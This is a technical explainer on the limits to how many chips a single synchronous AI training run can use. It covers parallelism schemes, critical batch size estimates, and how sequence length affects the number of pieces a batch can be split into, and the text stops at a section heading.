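# How many chips one synchronous AI training run can usefully employ

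## What limits the number of chips in one training run

Developers train large AI models on specialized processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and a single model can occupy thousands of these chips for weeks or months. In 2017, Google researchers trained the original Transformer, the design behind most current language models, on 8 chips for 12 hours. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 chips for around two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software Meta built to keep more than 100,000 chips working in step. Developers add chips because they cannot easily train for longer. Runs rarely last more than six months, since by then the hardware and methods risk being out of date.

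Money is not the only limit on how many chips one training run can usefully employ. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could spend $244 billion a year for three years, roughly the Apollo program's peak share of national output, and so buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), some 6,000 times its figure for GPT-4. But that estimate starts from chip prices, and the chips in one run have to divide a single job among themselves, so past some number there is little left for another chip to do.

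No one is close to controlling most AI chips now. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing capacity equal to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI also finds that the record size for a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### One training step

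A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. Developers split the training text into sequences, each of which the model reads as one training example. The sequence length is the number of tokens in a sequence. The batch is all the text the model processes for one update of its parameters, and the batch size is the number of tokens in it across all chips. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) put typical batch sizes at roughly 1 million to 10 million tokens in *The Life of a Token*. GPT-3's was about 3.2 million, which they calculate is about 26 copies of the *Divine Comedy* per update.

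A training step has four parts. In the forward pass, the model processes the sequences and predicts every next token. The backward pass then goes through the model's layers in reverse to compute the gradient, one number per parameter that measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. Next, the chips combine the gradients from all the text in the batch. Finally, the optimizer uses the combined gradient to update the parameters. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another, and extra chips can only speed up the work within a step.

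Avesani and colleagues give measured timings for a small case. One Nvidia L40S chip, training a model of about 128 million parameters, could hold 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens in one pass and processed about 105,000 tokens a second. The part of a batch that a chip processes in one pass is called a microbatch. A batch of 524,288 tokens makes 16 microbatches of this size, so one chip would need about five seconds per step, adding up gradients as it goes. Eight chips would process two microbatches each and finish the arithmetic in a little over half a second, but they would then have to combine their gradients, 256 megabytes on each chip, before any of them could continue.

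In synchronous training, all chips finish a step and combine their work before any begins the next, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. According to OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks*, asynchronous schemes, in which chips do not wait for one another, make learning less efficient, so in practice people generally stick with the synchronous approach.

Developers can partly avoid this limit by dividing the chips into groups. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method in which each group trains its own copy of the model and merges its results with the others' in the background, without waiting for slower groups. The resulting models performed about as well as models from ordinary synchronous training. Training within each group is still synchronous, so the limit on one run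 applies to each group. Chips can also do useful work outside the run, such as generating training data with an existing model, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that leading companies will shift computing power from the main training run toward such uses. A developer could therefore keep more chips busy than a single three-month synchronous run can usefully employ.

### Dividing the work among chips

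The eight chips in the example use data parallelism, meaning that each holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes a different part of the batch. A replica of a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Avesani and colleagues estimate that the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and that training often takes four to ten times as much memory as the parameters alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so several chips must share each replica. The number of chips per replica is called the model-parallel degree.

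Chips can share a replica in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication, so every chip computes part of every layer and the chips must exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers and passes the text from chip to chip in microbatches. Without microbatches, only one chip would be working at any moment. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, or experts, with each token passing through only a few. It places different experts on different chips. Sequence parallelism splits one training example over several chips, which requires extra communication because the model relates each token to earlier ones in the sequence. Since tensor parallelism requires the most frequent exchanges, developers generally keep it within a node, a group of chips with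 very fast links between them, such as a server with eight H100s.

Whatever the mix of methods, the number of chips in the run equals the number of pieces the developer can cut the batch into, times the number of chips that can work on each piece. Each piece goes to one replica, so this equals the number of replicas times the model-parallel degree.

Suppose a model trains on batches of 32,000 tokens, split into 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens each. If the smallest piece worth giving to a replica is one sequence, and up to four chips can share a replica, then the run can employ 32 × 4 = 128 chips, and a 129th chip would have nothing to work on. Either doubling the batch to 64,000 tokens or spreading each replica over eight chips would raise the limit to 256. Doubling the sequence length to 2,000 tokens would instead leave the original batch with only 16 sequences and lower the limit to 64 chips.

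Actual runs have the same structure. According to Epoch AI, Falcon-180B's training run used 4,096 chips, divided into 64 replicas, each with 8 pipeline stages of 8 tensor-parallel chips.

### Soft, gradual and hard limits

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers from Google DeepMind, states that the goal of adding chips is a proportional rise in throughput, the number of tokens the run processes per second. A run can fall short of that goal, or reach it and still gain little because the additional tokens barely improve the model. The obstacles differ in what happens if a developer keeps adding chips.

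The limit on batch size is soft. The gradient from one batch is an estimate, much as an opinion poll estimates a population's views from a sample, and more tokens make it more accurate. Up to a point called the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Beyond it, the estimate is already good and extra tokens improve it little, so the number of steps falls less than proportionally. The run still gets shorter, but the model learns less per token.

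*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) reports how many steps small models needed at different batch sizes. It counts a batch size as useful up to the critical batch size, which is the largest batch that needs at most 20 percent more steps than proportional scaling predicts. Suppose a run needs 10,000 steps at 1 million tokens per step. Proportional scaling predicts 2,500 steps at 4 million tokens per step. If the run needs 3,000, the larger batch just passes, and the chips process 12 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

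Zhang and colleagues say that another percentage would serve as well, and a developer with chips to spare might accept more waste. The gain is limited, though, because the curve they fitted to their measurements has a minimum number of steps that a run needs however large the batch. On that curve, a run at the 20 percent mark takes at most about six times the minimum. Even with unlimited chips, larger batches could therefore cut the number of steps by a factor of about six at best, and halving it would take a batch at least two and a half times as large. Their largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters, so this is a rough guide for the biggest models. The optimizer matters too. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), the newer optimizer Muon clearly outperformed the widely used AdamW when training started with smaller batches and then used a large batch for most of the run.

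Data movement limits the number of chips gradually, by lowering utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the run actually uses. Utilization falls when chips wait for data. In plain data parallelism, every replica must exchange a gradient as large as the model at each step, however many tokens it has processed. Halving each replica's piece of the batch therefore halves the arithmetic time but not the exchange time. Chips can do both at once, so they start waiting only once the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Small workloads can also leave a single chip underused. The L40S that processed 105,000 tokens a second with 32 sequences at a time processed about 65,000 with one.

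Adding chips at this stage still speeds up the run, but by less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate that utilization would typically fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips would run at half the utilization and do four times as much work per second. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports a milder measured loss at a smaller scale. In tests of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer, the largest run reached about 80 percent of the speed that proportional scaling would give, after considerable tuning.

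For data movement, the test of usefulness is the one that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply in their simulations: the run's utilization must stay at or above 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. The comparison is with a chip at work and not with its specification sheet. If one chip by itself sustains 70 percent of its peak speed, the run passes at 56 percent or more. (The Alps figure resembles this test but is a different measure, since it compares speeds at different cluster sizes.)

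Network delay sets a hard limit on how much adding chips can shorten a training step. Even a tiny message takes time to arrive, and more time over longer distances. Si and colleagues report delays 30 times as long between data center buildings as within one rack. A model's layers must run in order, forward and then backward, and chips that share a replica through tensor parallelism must exchange results at every layer. These delays add up to a minimum step time. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with 120 layers and four rounds of calculation and exchange per layer, at 9 microseconds per round, needs a little over 4 milliseconds per step. Ordinary steps are far longer. How To Scale Your Model calculates about 300 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on 4,096 TPUs.

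A developer short of bandwidth can buy more, or add chips and accept that they will sit idle some of the time. Neither helps when the limit is network delay. Once the training steps are as short as the network allows, doubling the number of chips halves their utilization and the run finishes no sooner, unless the developer changes the model, the batch size or the network.

The ceiling is the largest number of chips a run can use before adding more stops being useful, so it depends on the test for usefulness. Chips at the ceiling are less productive than chips in a small run. At the limit of both tests, the run processes 20 percent more tokens than it would with a small batch and its chips work at 80 percent of their usual speed, so each chip contributes about two-thirds as much.

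## Estimating the critical batch size

The number of chips a run can use rises in proportion to its batch size, so an error in the critical batch size causes a proportional error in the estimated maximum number of chips. Developers have to estimate this value because it depends on the amount of training data, the stage of training and the optimizer, and the main published measurements stop at models of 7 billion parameters. Estimates for the largest runs combine a theory from 2018, experiments on small models and considerable extrapolation.

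### The price of a larger batch

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a single update of the model can achieve. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's prediction error. Call the exact gradient over all the training data G. The estimate of G from a batch of size B has a random error whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/B. If the optimizer moves the parameters against this estimate with a step size ε, the expected loss after the update is approximately

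L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here L is the loss before the update, the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and the matrix Σ describes how much the gradient varies from one training example to the next. The term ε|G|² is the gain from moving downhill. The term with ½ε² is the penalty for overshooting where the loss curves upward, and the random error in the gradient adds to it. With the best possible ε, the loss falls by

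ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

and ΔL_max is the improvement that a perfect gradient would bring. At B = B_noise, an update achieves half of that, so beyond this point even an unlimited batch could at most double its effect.

A run whose updates each achieve only part of the possible progress needs correspondingly more of them. Write B_crit for the noise scale averaged over the run and S_min for the number of steps the run would need with an unlimited batch. The number of steps is then

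S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

and the number of tokens, which is the batch size times the number of steps, is

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

where E_min = S_min × B_crit is the number of tokens the run would need with a very small batch.

The derivation covers one update at one point in training, but G and Σ change as the model learns. McCandlish and colleagues therefore tested the two formulas on complete training runs, on tasks from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. They trained at many batch sizes and tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for each one. In most cases the measured trade-off between steps and data followed the curve closely.

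At B = B_crit, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum number of tokens. If a developer quadruples the number of chips and gives each chip the same amount of text per step, the batch grows to four times B_crit. The number of steps falls from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum, so the run is 1.6 times as fast. The number of tokens rises from 2 to 5 times the minimum, so the run uses 2.5 times as much compute. Even an unlimited batch would make the run only twice as fast as at B_crit.

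| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × B_crit | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 × B_crit | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |

The 20 percent test of Zhang and colleagues puts the critical batch size much lower on this curve. Tokens exceed the minimum by 20 percent when the batch is one-fifth of B_crit, so the critical batch size for the same run is about one-fifth as large by their definition as by the 2018 one. Exceeding this smaller batch size also takes proportionally less extra compute. A batch four times as large makes the run 2.7 times faster for 1.5 times the compute. A figure for the critical batch size therefore means little without its tolerance, and estimates in the rest of this section use the stricter 20 percent test unless noted otherwise.

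### The gradient noise scale

Fitting the curve takes many complete training runs, so McCandlish and colleagues also looked for something cheaper. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel out of B_noise and leave

tr(Σ) / |G|²

which is the total variance of the gradient between examples, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. This ratio is the simple form of the gradient noise scale. Real loss surfaces curve very unequally, as McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge, but the ratio has the advantage that a developer can measure it almost for free.

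On average, the squared length of a gradient computed from B tokens equals |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Data-parallel training already produces gradients at two batch sizes, one from each replica and one from averaging all the replicas, and their squared lengths are enough to solve for |G|² and tr(Σ). Suppose a replica's gradient from 1,000 tokens has a squared length of 101, and the average over 100,000 tokens has a squared length of 2. Then |G|² is 1, tr(Σ) is 100,000, and the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 100,000 tokens.

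In the 2018 experiments, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from tens of examples to millions. The only language model tested was an LSTM, an older type of network than the Transformer. Its critical batch size was about 100,000 tokens over the whole run, and its average noise scale was 150,000. At the start of training, these were only 700 and 1,000. The noise scale rises during training because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the variation between examples stays roughly constant. LSTMs of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss, and larger models ended with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss.

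OpenAI's report on GPT-3 mentions the noise scale. But in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it with direct measurements on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it did not follow the same trend during training either. They point to two assumptions that don't hold in modern training. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but language-model developers mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradient. The simple ratio also assumes equal curvature in all directions. A developer who wants an absolute number of tokens would need a factor to convert the noise scale to the critical batch size, and nobody knows whether a stable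 one exists.

### Growth with training data

Zhang and colleagues measured the critical batch size by counting training steps instead of using the noise scale. They trained five Transformers, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on web text in sequences of 512 tokens. The target for each model was the loss that a run with 256 sequences per batch reached after about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between model size and data. They then counted the steps needed to reach the same loss with other batch sizes, from 64 to 16,384 sequences.

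The critical batch size grew from about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model, which trained on 1.7 billion tokens, to about 1.3 million for the largest, which trained on 24.6 billion. Because the larger models trained on more data, the team ran two more sets of experiments to separate the effects of model size and data. With the data fixed at 3.1 billion tokens, the critical batch size rose only as the 0.087 power of the number of parameters, so a model 14 times larger had a critical batch size about a quarter higher. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters and the amount of data varying, the critical batch size grew about as much as it had when both changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason for the weak effect of model size, which is that beyond a certain width, making a suitably configured network wider barely changes how it trains.

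Their fitted law for data is

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens in millions and the result is a number of 512-token sequences. (The caption to their forecasts gives D in billions, but the forecasts themselves come out only with D in millions.) For 15 trillion tokens, about the length of the training run for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, the law gives about 54,000 sequences, or 28 million tokens. For 250 trillion tokens it gives about 104 million tokens. These conversions assume that tokens matter more than the number of sequences, and Zhang and colleagues did find similar behavior at sequence lengths up to 4,096.

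The longest run behind the fit had 24.6 billion tokens, so the estimates for 15 trillion and 250 trillion tokens extrapolate about 600-fold and 10,000-fold. Over such distances a small error in the exponent matters. If the critical batch size grew as the 0.42 power beyond the tested range, the estimate for 250 trillion tokens would fall by more than a third. The paper's fit for a tolerance of 50 percent instead of 20 is 30.50 × D^0.44, which gives about 22 million tokens at 15 trillion. That is smaller than the 20 percent estimate, but a looser tolerance should allow a larger batch, so the two laws can't both hold that far out.

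GPT-3 provides a loose check on a shorter extrapolation. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, 12 times the tested length. For that run the law gives a critical batch size of 4.4 million tokens, and OpenAI used 3.2 million. This suggests that the law's estimate is reasonable at that length, though a developer's choice of batch size is weaker evidence than a measurement.

### The OLMo plateau

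Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size at a given moment in a run with a method they call branched training. They started from checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From each checkpoint they continued training with several different batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Every branch trained for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss was within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size.

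In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The similar results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that model size matters little. The last 7B checkpoint was from step 477,000, which at OLMo's standard batch of 1,024 documents is about 2 trillion tokens, 80 times the longest run behind the power law.

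If the critical batch size starts low, a large batch wastes the most computation at the beginning of a run. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained a 1B model with a batch of 1,024 documents at first, 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and 4,096 after 503 billion. The full run, including a final 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, took 43 percent fewer steps than a run that stayed at 1,024 documents, and its loss was slightly lower (2.543 against 2.549), though the small-batch model scored slightly higher on a set of question-answering tasks.

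The saving was only 43 percent because these runs were short, at 608 billion tokens before the final phase. On the same schedule, a run as long as the original OLMo 1B run, which had 4 trillion tokens, would spend most of its time at the largest batch and save about 70 percent of its steps. The third model in the comparison used a batch of 4,096 documents from the first step. It saved 75 percent of the steps and ended with a loss of 2.551, only 0.002 worse than the small-batch model. A batch of 17 million tokens was thus nearly harmless even in a run of 608 billion tokens, for which the law of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of only about 6 million tokens.

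### Reconciling the plateau with the power law

The plateau and the power law agree fairly well over the range that the OLMo experiments covered. The power law gives a critical batch size of about 11 million tokens at 2 trillion training tokens, and 17 million at about 5 trillion. Beyond that, the power law's estimate keeps rising above the plateau of 17 million.

Some of the difference arises because Merrill and colleagues estimated the critical batch size at one moment, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated the best single value for a whole run. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the best fixed batch size is the average of the momentary values. If the momentary value grows as the square root of the tokens processed so far, the average grows as the square root of the run's length, which is close to the power law.

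The result is different if the momentary value rises in a straight line for the first 500 billion tokens and then stays flat. The average over a run of 500 billion tokens is then half the plateau, and over a run of 1 trillion it is three-quarters. Doubling the length therefore raises the average by 50 percent, which is more than under the power law. But between 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the average rises only from 95 to 97.5 percent of the plateau. A power law could therefore fit short runs very well and still be no guide to long ones. Every run used to fit the power law ended at or before 25 billion tokens, when the OLMo models' critical batch size was still climbing.

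The plateau may result partly from the method. Each branch had only 2 billion tokens to recover from the change of batch size, which is about 120 steps at 17 million tokens per batch and about 60 at 34 million, the largest batch tested. Merrill and colleagues note that a longer window could produce larger estimates. They also chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily, and it could mask a slow rise.

The available measurements don't settle which account is right, but for a run of 10 trillion tokens or more, the OLMo result deserves more weight because it comes from models that had already processed trillions of tokens. The power law is better treated as a guide to how much higher the true figure might be.

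### Optimal and critical batch size

In the 2018 model, a larger batch never saves tokens, so a developer would use one only to finish training sooner. Two studies from 2026 start from the observation that language models trained with AdamW don't follow this pattern.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, writes the final loss as the sum of a constant floor and three terms that shrink as the model size, the batch size and the number of steps increase. With a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch means fewer steps, so the loss is lowest at some intermediate batch size, called the optimal batch size. Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 results from an earlier study by Li and colleagues and found that the optimum grows as about the 0.57 power of the number of tokens and doesn't depend on model size. He also used the formula to calculate how many steps a run needs to reach a given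 loss, and reproduced the pattern in the data of Zhang and colleagues, in which more training tokens shift the curve and more parameters barely do.

Schaipp also calculated how much compute a developer wastes by missing the optimal batch size. As a rule of thumb, the batch sizes that waste at most 5 percent span a factor of four. If that range is centered on the optimum, a batch of twice the optimal size wastes only about 5 percent. The formula's fitted loss floor is close to zero, although no model can predict text perfectly, and its loss estimates are inaccurate at the largest and smallest token budgets, so he had to fit a separate curve to obtain the factor of four.

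In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a learning-rate schedule that many developers now use, in which the rate warms up, stays constant for most of the run and then decays. They trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of up to 7.5 million tokens. During the constant phase, small batches reached a moderate loss with fewer tokens, but larger batches needed fewer tokens to reach lower losses, which the 2018 formulas rule out. They argue that each target loss has a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches it, and an optimal batch size that needs the fewest tokens, and that both rise as the target loss falls.

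This result depends partly on the setup, because Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, while the 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for each. In their derivation, the minimum batch size is proportional to the learning rate, so a developer could lower it by reducing the learning rate. The finding is still useful in practice, because real runs keep the learning rate constant for long stretches. In tests on two Qwen3-style models, raising the batch in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower training loss and better scores on two knowledge benchmarks than a fixed batch of 4 million. The advantage nearly vanished with weaker weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters from growing too large.

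These studies suggest that late in a long run, a batch of several million tokens may be most efficient even for a developer with few chips. The critical batch size is then larger than this optimum, by an amount that depends on how much waste the developer accepts.

### Rival growth laws

The slowest of several proposed rules for scaling batch size has it growing as the 1/6 power of compute, and this rule can be derived from the noise scale. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, |G|² is proportional to the loss that training can still remove. If the variation between examples stays constant, the noise scale grows as the inverse of that remaining loss. In a refit of the Chinchilla results that Schaipp quotes, the remaining loss is the sum of two terms, one falling as about the 0.35 power of model size and the other as about the 0.37 power of the number of tokens. When model size and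 tokens both grow with the square root of compute, the remaining loss falls as roughly the 0.18 power of compute, so the noise scale grows at about that rate, which is close to 1/6. This derivation relies on the same assumptions that failed in the OLMo experiments.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fitted a law to its own experiments in which the optimal batch size grows faster, as the 0.327 power of compute, or about the cube root. Zhang and colleagues' law falls between this and the 1/6 law. It has the critical batch size growing as about the 0.24 power of compute if the number of training tokens grows as the square root of compute. Starting from GPT-3's 3.2 million tokens, a thousandfold increase in compute would bring the batch to about 10 million tokens under the 1/6 law, 16 million under Zhang and colleagues' law and 31 million under DeepSeek's.

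Laws that come with a fitted coefficient also give absolute values, and these differ more than the exponents suggest. Schaipp converted several of them into tokens, which makes it possible to evaluate them at the same two lengths of run:

| Law | Grows with training tokens to the power | 15 trillion tokens | 250 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues, with 2,048-token sequences | 0.383 | 7 million | 20 million |
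| Zhang and colleagues | 0.47 | 28 million | 104 million |
| Schaipp | 0.566 | 19 million | 94 million |
| Li and colleagues | 0.571 | 19 million | 97 million |
| DeepSeek | 0.688 | 100 million | 690 million |

The laws of Schaipp and of Li and colleagues agree partly because they use the same training runs. Except for the law of Zhang and colleagues, the laws in the table describe a preferred batch size for a given token budget, and the critical batch size should be somewhat larger. Without DeepSeek's law, the steepest, the estimates for 15 trillion tokens range from 7 million to 28 million, with the OLMo plateau in the middle. At 250 trillion tokens, the estimates from the slowest-growing and fastest-growing laws differ by a factor of more than 30.

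### The effect of the optimizer

Nearly all of these measurements used Adam or AdamW. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and adjusts the update so that it has about equal strength in every direction. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, also reports the advantage with large batches that Muon had in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*.

The Essential AI team trained models of 500 million parameters with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, and increased the number of chips from 8 to 128 along with the batch. At each target loss, Muon gave better trade-offs between training time and compute than AdamW. AdamW always needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, and in a 1-billion-parameter model the ratio between their token counts stayed the same or grew as the batch got larger. In models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters,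 AdamW needed about 2 billion extra tokens each time to reach one particular loss.

The ratio held or grew well past the critical batch size, so a developer using Muon can use a larger batch than one using AdamW for the same total compute. These results don't show how much Muon raises the critical batch size, because an optimizer can save tokens at every batch size and still reach diminishing returns at the same point. The longest of the main comparison runs used 50 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether Muon's advantage persists over trillions.

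Theory doesn't supply the missing factor either. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka, 2025) derives a lower bound on Muon's critical batch size, which it defines as the batch size that minimizes total computation. The bound depends on quantities that a developer can't observe directly, such as the variance of the gradient, so it gives no absolute number. It does show that raising Muon's momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly halves the bound. It seems safest to note that estimates based on AdamW may be too low for Muon, without multiplying them by any particular factor.

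### Three batch sizes for the calculation

The evidence supports a range too wide for a single number, so the calculation of the ceiling uses three batch sizes.

The low case is 4 million tokens, a little above GPT-3's batch size. The developers of Falcon-180B used about 4 million, which is also the baseline in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. This case needs no extrapolation, since developers have trained large models this way. But they may have chosen the batch size to suit the chips they had, and larger batches might have worked equally well.

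The middle case is 17 million tokens, the level at which the OLMo models' critical batch size stopped growing. It is the largest figure backed by direct measurements from runs of trillions of tokens, and it is close to the 19 million that two of the fitted laws give for 15 trillion tokens. It assumes that a plateau in models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters also holds for models a hundred times larger. The weak effect of model size in both sets of experiments supports that assumption, though neither team tested models that large.

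The high case is 60 million tokens. Outside analysts have speculated that OpenAI reached this batch size in training GPT-4, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. The law of Zhang and colleagues gives 28 million tokens for a run of 15 trillion training tokens, 60 million for about 80 trillion, and 104 million for 250 trillion. In a run shorter than about 80 trillion tokens, a batch of 60 million would waste more compute than the 20 percent test allows, unless Muon or another optimizer has raised the critical batch size. If the OLMo plateau is real, a batch of 60 million would fail the test in a run of any length.

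## Sequence length and the smallest useful workload per chip

The number of pieces in a batch limits how many replicas can work on it, so the calculation needs a smallest useful piece. Splitting a sequence is inefficient because the model's attention mechanism relates each token to earlier ones. A chip that receives too few tokens also spends much of its time moving weights in and out of memory instead of calculating.

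### One sequence per microbatch

The simplest rule gives every microbatch at least one whole sequence, so that

number of pieces = batch size / sequence length

Data parallelism is cheap under this rule because no token depends on the text of another sequence, so replicas have nothing to exchange until they combine their gradients. The table gives the number of whole sequences in each of the three batch sizes. (The two smaller batches are powers of two, 4,194,304 and 16,777,216 tokens.)

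| Batch size | 8,192 tokens per sequence | 131,072 tokens | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 512 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 17 million | 2,048 | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| 60 million | 7,324 | 457 | 228 | 57 |

One sequence is a lower limit, but developers usually process more at once. They generally choose the largest microbatch that fits in a chip's memory, because larger microbatches raise throughput (Avesani et al.).

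Long sequences also need not restrict the whole run. Arcee trained Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, on 17 trillion tokens, using sequences of 8,192 tokens for the main part of the run and about 256,000 tokens only in a final phase (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The 8,192-token column therefore describes most of such a run.

Arcee's batches were larger than any in the table. It began with 12,288 sequences per batch, or 101 million tokens, and after 4.9 trillion tokens of training it moved to 16,384 sequences, or 134 million tokens, to improve throughput. On 2,048 chips, the larger batch gave each chip eight sequences. Arcee used the Muon optimizer for most of the model. The run shows that a large model can train at this batch size, but it doesn't show how many tokens a smaller batch would have saved. The high case of 60 million tokens is therefore not an upper limit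 on what developers will try.

### Tokens or sequences

The table assumes that the critical batch size is a fixed number of tokens. If it were a fixed number of sequences, longer sequences would not reduce the number of pieces. The OLMo plateau of about 4,096 sequences fits either reading, because Merrill and colleagues measured it only with sequences of 4,096 tokens. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, the batch could hold about 128 sequences if the limit is in tokens, or about 4,096 sequences (537 million tokens) if it is in sequences. This 32-fold difference doubles whenever the sequence length doubles.

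Zhang and colleagues compared sequence lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens in a model with 151 million parameters. Larger batches reduced the number of steps by similar factors at all four lengths. The meaning of this result depends on whether batch size was measured in sequences or tokens. The paper uses sequences elsewhere but doesn't state the unit for this test. If the factors match at equal numbers of sequences, the critical batch size in tokens is eight times as large at length 4,096 as at length 512. If they match at equal numbers of tokens, it is the same at every length. The test is therefore weak support for measuring batch size in tokens.

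*On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (Islamov, Machacek and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with Scion, an optimizer related to Muon, and measured how much the gradient varied from batch to batch. With the sequence length fixed at 1,024, the variance fell as about the 0.9 power of the number of sequences, or by a factor of about 1.9 per doubling. With the number of sequences fixed at 512, it fell as about the 1.1 power of their length, or by a factor of about 2.1 per doubling. Lengthening the sequences therefore reduced gradient noise about as much as adding the same number of tokens in new sequences.

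Islamov and colleagues also trained the model on 1.3 billion tokens with different batch sizes and sequence lengths. Batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens reached a validation loss of 3.377, and batches of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens reached 3.379. With twice as many tokens per step, the losses were 3.407 for 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens and 3.422 for 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The longer sequences did slightly worse, perhaps because the validation text always came in sequences of 1,024 tokens. This comparison is less informative than the variance measurement because these batches were already larger than the best one for so short a run, so the small number of steps hurt the result more than noise did.

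The two main estimates of the critical batch size at 2 trillion training tokens also agree better in tokens than in sequences. The law of Zhang and colleagues gives about 21,000 sequences, or 11 million tokens, and the OLMo experiments give about 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The methods differ, so this is only a rough check.

None of these experiments used sequences much longer than 4,096 tokens, and the token count could become misleading for longer ones. Tokens from one document share a subject and style, so their gradients partly repeat one another. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) models this theoretically by replacing the number of tokens with a smaller effective sample size.

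Arcee ran into this problem because its software packed documents end to end and cut the result into sequences, so a long document could fill several sequences in a row. The team then built a buffer that holds thousands of documents and draws the next stretch of text from one of them at random. In a small experiment, a model trained without the buffer needed about twice the batch size to get the same step-to-step variation in loss as one trained with it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the developers cut long documents into sequences of about 16,000 tokens and scatter them with a global shuffle.

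Neither remedy can split a sequence made of one long document, because such a sequence is meant to teach the model to use distant text. The critical batch size in tokens therefore probably rises somewhat with sequence length when the documents themselves are long. Counting tokens is still the better-supported choice, but it may understate the number of pieces for sequences of 100,000 tokens or more.

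How easily chips can divide a sequence depends on its contents as well as its length. The Beam developers use a mask that lets each token attend only to tokens in its own document. A 16,000-token sequence made of ten short documents then behaves like ten short sequences, and chips could split it at the document boundaries without exchanging data to compute attention.

### Splitting one sequence over several chips

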